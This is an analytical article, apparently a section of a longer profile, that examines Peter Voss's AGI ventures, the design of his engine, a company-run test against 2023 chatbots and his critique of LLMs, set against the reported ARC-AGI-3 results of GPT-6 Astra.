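Richard Koffler headed Smart Action in August 2009, according to socalTECH, but by March 2010 Voss was chief executive. Voss ran the company until 2013, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. Lewis, a former Deloitte consultant who specialized in customer service, took over that year, and Voss stayed on for a time as chief scientist.

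It is hard to tell how much of the AGI engine remained in the product after that. In 2015, Lewis still described the Brain as the foundation of every application and traced it to Voss's original research. But he was selling the product, and he did not explain how the Brain worked or what it had in common with the 2002 pattern network.

In January 2024, SmartAction launched NOVA, a new platform for designing agents (SmartAction, 2024). The company advertised drag-and-drop design, "Pre-Built Steps", "Robust Guard Rails" and a service for tuning each agent after it goes live. In 2013 it had claimed that its agents needed no limiting scripts or decision trees, but with NOVA a person assembles at least part of the conversation in advance from ready-made pieces. None of these features requires an engine that learns for itself, though NOVA may still use some of the older software.

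The private equity firms Staley Capital and TVC Capital invested in a recapitalization of Smart Action in 2018. On 10 July 2024, Capacity (2024), a customer-support software company in St. Louis, announced that it had bought Smart Action and the Scottish speech-synthesis company CereProc. It kept the terms confidential. Capacity's chief executive, David Karandish, praised the NOVA platform, and the company did not mention Voss or artificial general intelligence in the announcement.

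## The later engines and the evidence for them

Voss had returned to research about ten years before Capacity bought Smart Action. AGI Innovations began with $4 million and a 30-month project to combine a2i2's earlier results in a new engine, according to Futurism. The engine was meant to understand natural language in depth, connect language to perception, and explore metacognition, the monitoring and directing of one's own thinking. This was a change from 2002, when Voss wanted to leave language until animal-level learning worked.

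In *The Secret is Out*, an undated essay apparently from around the turn of 2026, Voss says that a prototype gave "several impressive demos" around 2019, but he does not describe them. Shortly afterwards the company, now called Aigo, went back to automating call centers and added many hand-written rules for language, logic and its clients' business. Voss calls this stepping into the "Narrow AI Trap (with eyes wide open)".

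The rules worked well commercially. In Boom Room's *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, an interview apparently from spring 2026, Voss says that the 1-800-Flowers group used to hire 3,000 people for two weeks around Valentine's Day. Aigo took over the group's chat support and automated 90% of it. Voss told InTechnology that the agent could also keep a separate profile of each customer, so it might remember that someone had bought chocolates for a niece's birthday and suggest them again a year later. But setup took several hundred thousand dollars' worth of work, because the software couldn't read the manuals and learn the job as a new employee would.

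The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, lists AGI Innovations among 72 active AGI projects. It classifies AGI Innovations as a small-to-medium private company without open-source code, and as one of only three projects that openly named profit as a goal, though the company also had humanitarian goals. The survey rates the project's engagement with safety as "moderate" because Voss acknowledged "risks and dangers" in a 2015 interview. He sounded less worried when he told Boom Room that the idea of AI killing everyone is "nonsense", though he still thinks it matters who brings AGI to market.

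The listing is slight evidence of actual work on AGI, because the survey used a separate list for 39 other projects that professed an interest in AGI but showed hardly any work on it. The survey did not assess any project's progress.

### What changed in the design

In late 2024 Voss put the commercial business on hold. His team took the call-center engine, removed the hand-written rules and restored its vision capability. Voss and Jovanović had already described a "recently launched" project with much the same aims in 2023, so the change was less abrupt than it may seem.

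The engine's core idea has not changed since 2002. It still keeps knowledge and skills in one store and learns one experience at a time, without backpropagation. Voss now calls the store a vector graph. Like the first engine's network, the graph links feature vectors to one another, and activation within it serves as short-term memory.

The main addition is symbolic reasoning, which works step by step on explicit statements. Voss calls the combination of this with pattern matching an "integrated neuro-symbolic architecture". Suppose the engine has learned that Rover is a dog and that dogs are animals. It could use pattern matching to recognize Rover in a blurred picture. If told that a shop does not admit animals, it could use symbolic reasoning to conclude that Rover has to wait outside. Both processes would use the same stored concept of a dog, so the engine would not have to translate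 between two separate systems.

This brings Voss closer to Novamente, whose explicit logic he and Legg had criticized for lacking grounding. He could answer that his engine learns its symbols from experience, but Pennachin and Goertzel said the same of Novamente.

The store has to be fast because every act of recognition or reasoning consults it. Voss and Jovanović compared it with Neo4j, a commercial graph database. Aigo's store found a node a million times in 446 milliseconds, while Neo4j took about twelve and a half minutes. This is useful engineering, but a store built into a program's own memory should be much faster than a separate database. The test measured lookup speed and did not check whether the entries were correct.

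By 2023 the commercial version of the engine no longer handled any input except text and speech. It had also lost the low-level vectors that the 2002 design depended on, and the team had to put them back. The 2023 roadmap lists "abstraction/concept formation" as something to add, as did Voss's 2002 list of future work. Yet he told Boom Room that his first prototype already embodied the essentials of human intelligence, including the ability to form abstract concepts.

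### The argument from concepts

Voss and Jovanović argue that a general learner has to store what it learns as concepts arranged in levels. The engine combines features from the senses into a concept of a particular thing, such as Rover, then groups Rover with similar things under "dog", and dogs with other creatures under "animal". New information can change a concept at any level. Each concept can have as many features as it needs, since a bouncing ball and a human face have little in common.

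Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, also use vectors, and Voss and Jovanović credit the vectors with much of the models' power. But they object that the vectors' numbers reflect which words occur together in text, when they should reflect the features of real things. They also object that every vector has the same length, whatever it represents, and that the vectors are fixed once training ends.

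Voss illustrated the first objection for InTechnology with word2vec, an older method of turning words into vectors. He said it puts "dog" closer to "cat" than to "puppy" because writers mention dogs and cats together more often. The example doesn't apply well to LLMs, because word2vec gives each word a single vector, whereas an LLM computes new vectors for a word in each sentence. An LLM can therefore treat "dog" differently in a passage about pets and in one about puppies. The third objection is much stronger, and Voss has relied on it most.

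### The company's test against chatbots

In August 2023 the company tested how well Aigo could learn new facts in conversation. It gave 419 simple statements to Aigo and to two leading chatbots of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Some statements revised earlier ones. For example, Tina first wants a dog and a cat, then only a cat. The testers then asked 737 questions and counted an answer as correct if it was relevant, grammatical and based on the right information.

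Aigo scored 88.89%, Claude 2 scored 35.33%, and GPT-4 scored less than 1%. Aigo started with only a few thousand general concepts, such as "person" and "red", so it clearly learned most of the facts during the test. Neither 88.89% nor 35.33% matches a whole number of correct answers out of 737, so the scoring must have involved partial credit or a different number of questions.

The format suited Aigo. An LLM can process only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The GPT-4 version in the test had a window of 8,000 tokens. At a rough guess of 12 tokens per statement and 25 per question and answer, the whole test would take about 23,000. If it was run as one conversation, the early facts would have dropped out of GPT-4's window long before the end, and its score would then mostly reflect the size of that window. Claude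 2 had a window of 100,000 tokens and still did badly, which is better evidence that LLMs of that time were poor at keeping track of many small facts.

Voss's company designed the test, ran it and marked the answers. Voss and Jovanović say that outsiders should ideally write such benchmarks, to reduce the risk of testing what a system can do instead of what it should be able to do. A test of storing and retrieving simple facts favors a program built around a database of facts. The test also provides no evidence about the LLMs of 2026, which are several generations newer than those tested.

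### "Roughly 3 and 4-year-old"

The current goal is an AGI that runs on one ordinary computer and can learn any job an educated person could do remotely, with no more help or time than that person would need. Voss's team teaches the engine as one would teach a child, starting with examples tied to things it can perceive. About half of the 12 staff are what he calls "AI psychologists", who write the curriculum and tests.

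Voss reports that the engine has reached the language and reasoning of "roughly" a three- or four-year-old, after less than ten person-years of work and with no spending on cloud computing for training. The team was working toward the level of a five-year-old. That is impressively little effort if the description is accurate, though the figure presumably excludes the two decades of work on the earlier engines.

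The ages are hard to interpret because a program might match a three-year-old at following a story but fail completely at guessing what another person wants or finding a toy that has rolled under a chair. Voss says the company checks each stage with its own benchmarks and with standard cognitive tests, including tests of learning new tasks, but he does not name the standard tests or give any scores. He told Boom Room that the team runs more than 20,000 lines of regression tests on each new version to check that the engine still behaves as well as it did before. These tests are good engineering practice, but they can't show how the engine would handle questions its teachers hadn't thought of.

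The team also retrains the engine from scratch whenever it improves the algorithms. Retraining takes between a few minutes and a couple of hours, so mistakes in the curriculum are easy to correct. But starting over each time also suggests that no single copy has yet had to accumulate knowledge for years without losing or confusing what it learned earlier, which is the ability that matters most to Voss's argument.

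Outsiders have had little to examine. Voss and Jovanović link to two video demonstrations, of a web chat agent and a companion for elderly people, but both predate the new engine. Voss says he will release the technology publicly once the company has fully validated its learning and reasoning. That may be a sensible precaution, but until then outsiders have to take his word for what the engine can do.

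### Eighteen months

Voss expects to reach adult level within 18 to 24 months if he can hire about 50 more people. He sees no fundamental theoretical or technical obstacle, only many specific problems that need more staff. In the spring 2026 interview, he estimated that reaching the level of a college graduate would take about 18 months, again depending on funding, which he was still looking for.

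Voss has given such timelines before. During the AGI Innovations years, he discussed with Emerj 18 months and three years as possible timelines for near-human AGI to become viable in the market. Emerj treated neither as a firm prediction. Both periods ended years ago, and meanwhile the company built a call-center product that depended on hand-written rules. Even earlier, *Peter Voss on AI* (Danaylov, 2014) referred to Voss's "[revised] optimism" about the timeline, so Voss had evidently changed his mind at least once by then.

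Voss blames the delays on money. He told Boom Room that twice a team spent about five years on development and then had to commercialize the result, partly because investors wanted it. The explanation is plausible, given what happened at Smart Action. But it makes the new forecast hard to test, because the 18 months start only when somebody pays for the extra staff. A team five times as large would also help only if he is right that he already knows how to solve the remaining problems.

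### Can a language model learn on the job?

The investors Voss needs have mostly put their money into LLMs, which he calls a "dead end", according to Keen On America. His main reason is that an LLM does not change as people use it. Engineers train it on an enormous amount of text and then fix its internal settings, so he calls it "read-only". A user can put new information in the context window or an external database, but that doesn't change the model. But a person reading a technical paper compares each sentence with what they already know and may revise their beliefs before reaching the next one.

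Training a finished model further tends to damage what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Research on continual learning tries to prevent this. Voss told Boom Room that he had co-authored a review of more than 200 papers on such attempts, and he concluded that LLMs can never learn incrementally while they depend on backpropagation or reinforcement learning. That conclusion is too strong, because even 200 failed attempts would show only that the problem is hard. His own engine also uses "some reinforcement learning", so he presumably objects to how LLM developers use it.

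Voss also argues that LLMs are inefficient. A child learns language from a few million words, while an LLM needs trillions, and a brain runs on 20 watts, not 20 gigawatts. The power comparison is unfair because it sets one brain against data centers that serve a vast number of people. The word comparison is better, though a child also has years of seeing and touching things. But an inefficient method can still lead to AGI. Voss plans to extract common-sense knowledge from LLMs, cross-checking one against another, so his engine would benefit indirectly from those trillions of words.

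The most useful evidence comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had been reached, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. It notes that neither man defined AGI and that the field has no generally accepted test for it.

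Voss told Boom Room that an AGI should be able to learn and carry out a new task as easily as a human, and that LLMs "fall dramatically short of that". ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability on a small scale. It puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, where it has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Earlier leading models had scored about 1%, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human.

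This counts heavily against Voss's claim, made only months earlier, that LLMs are nowhere near learning new tasks as people do. So do Astra's results in mathematics. Voss had told Boom Room that AI coding tools are impressive at work that people have done "millions of times before" but added perhaps 10% to his team's productivity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which had no existing solution to imitate. Astra is less reliable at some ordinary work, scoring 72.6% on a computer-use test and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The organization behind ARC-AGI-3 also warns that a near-perfect score on it does not prove AGI.

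These results do not show that Astra retains what it learns. Forrester concludes that self-learning "is here for one session". In 2024 Voss told InTechnology that he would reconsider if somebody could train a model in bulk and then update it in real time. Astra's results do not meet that condition, because a model can master a game by keeping track of what has happened, without changing its internal settings.

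It is less clear that the condition is the right one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard software for ARC-AGI-3 lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra also wrote its own program libraries during play. A system that saved such notes and programs and used them again a month later would have learned something lasting in a practical sense. Voss would reply that this knowledge remains outside the model, so the model can't integrate it with the rest of its knowledge. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% supports his view that memory is important, but it also shows how much a model can gain from better memory without retraining.

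A longer trial could test the two views. An employer could give an LLM agent the same job for six months, let it keep notes without restriction, and see whether it improved as steadily as a new employee. If it stopped improving once the notes became long and contradictory, Voss's argument would look much stronger.

Voss's engine could be tested on ARC-AGI-3 now. Voss and Jovanović object that existing benchmarks are unsuitable for an early AGI because they demand specialized skills or wide knowledge, but ARC-AGI-3 requires no language and little knowledge of the world. It is also quite similar to the maze explorer that Voss proposed in 2002, in which the engine had to discover for itself which objects were good and which were bad.
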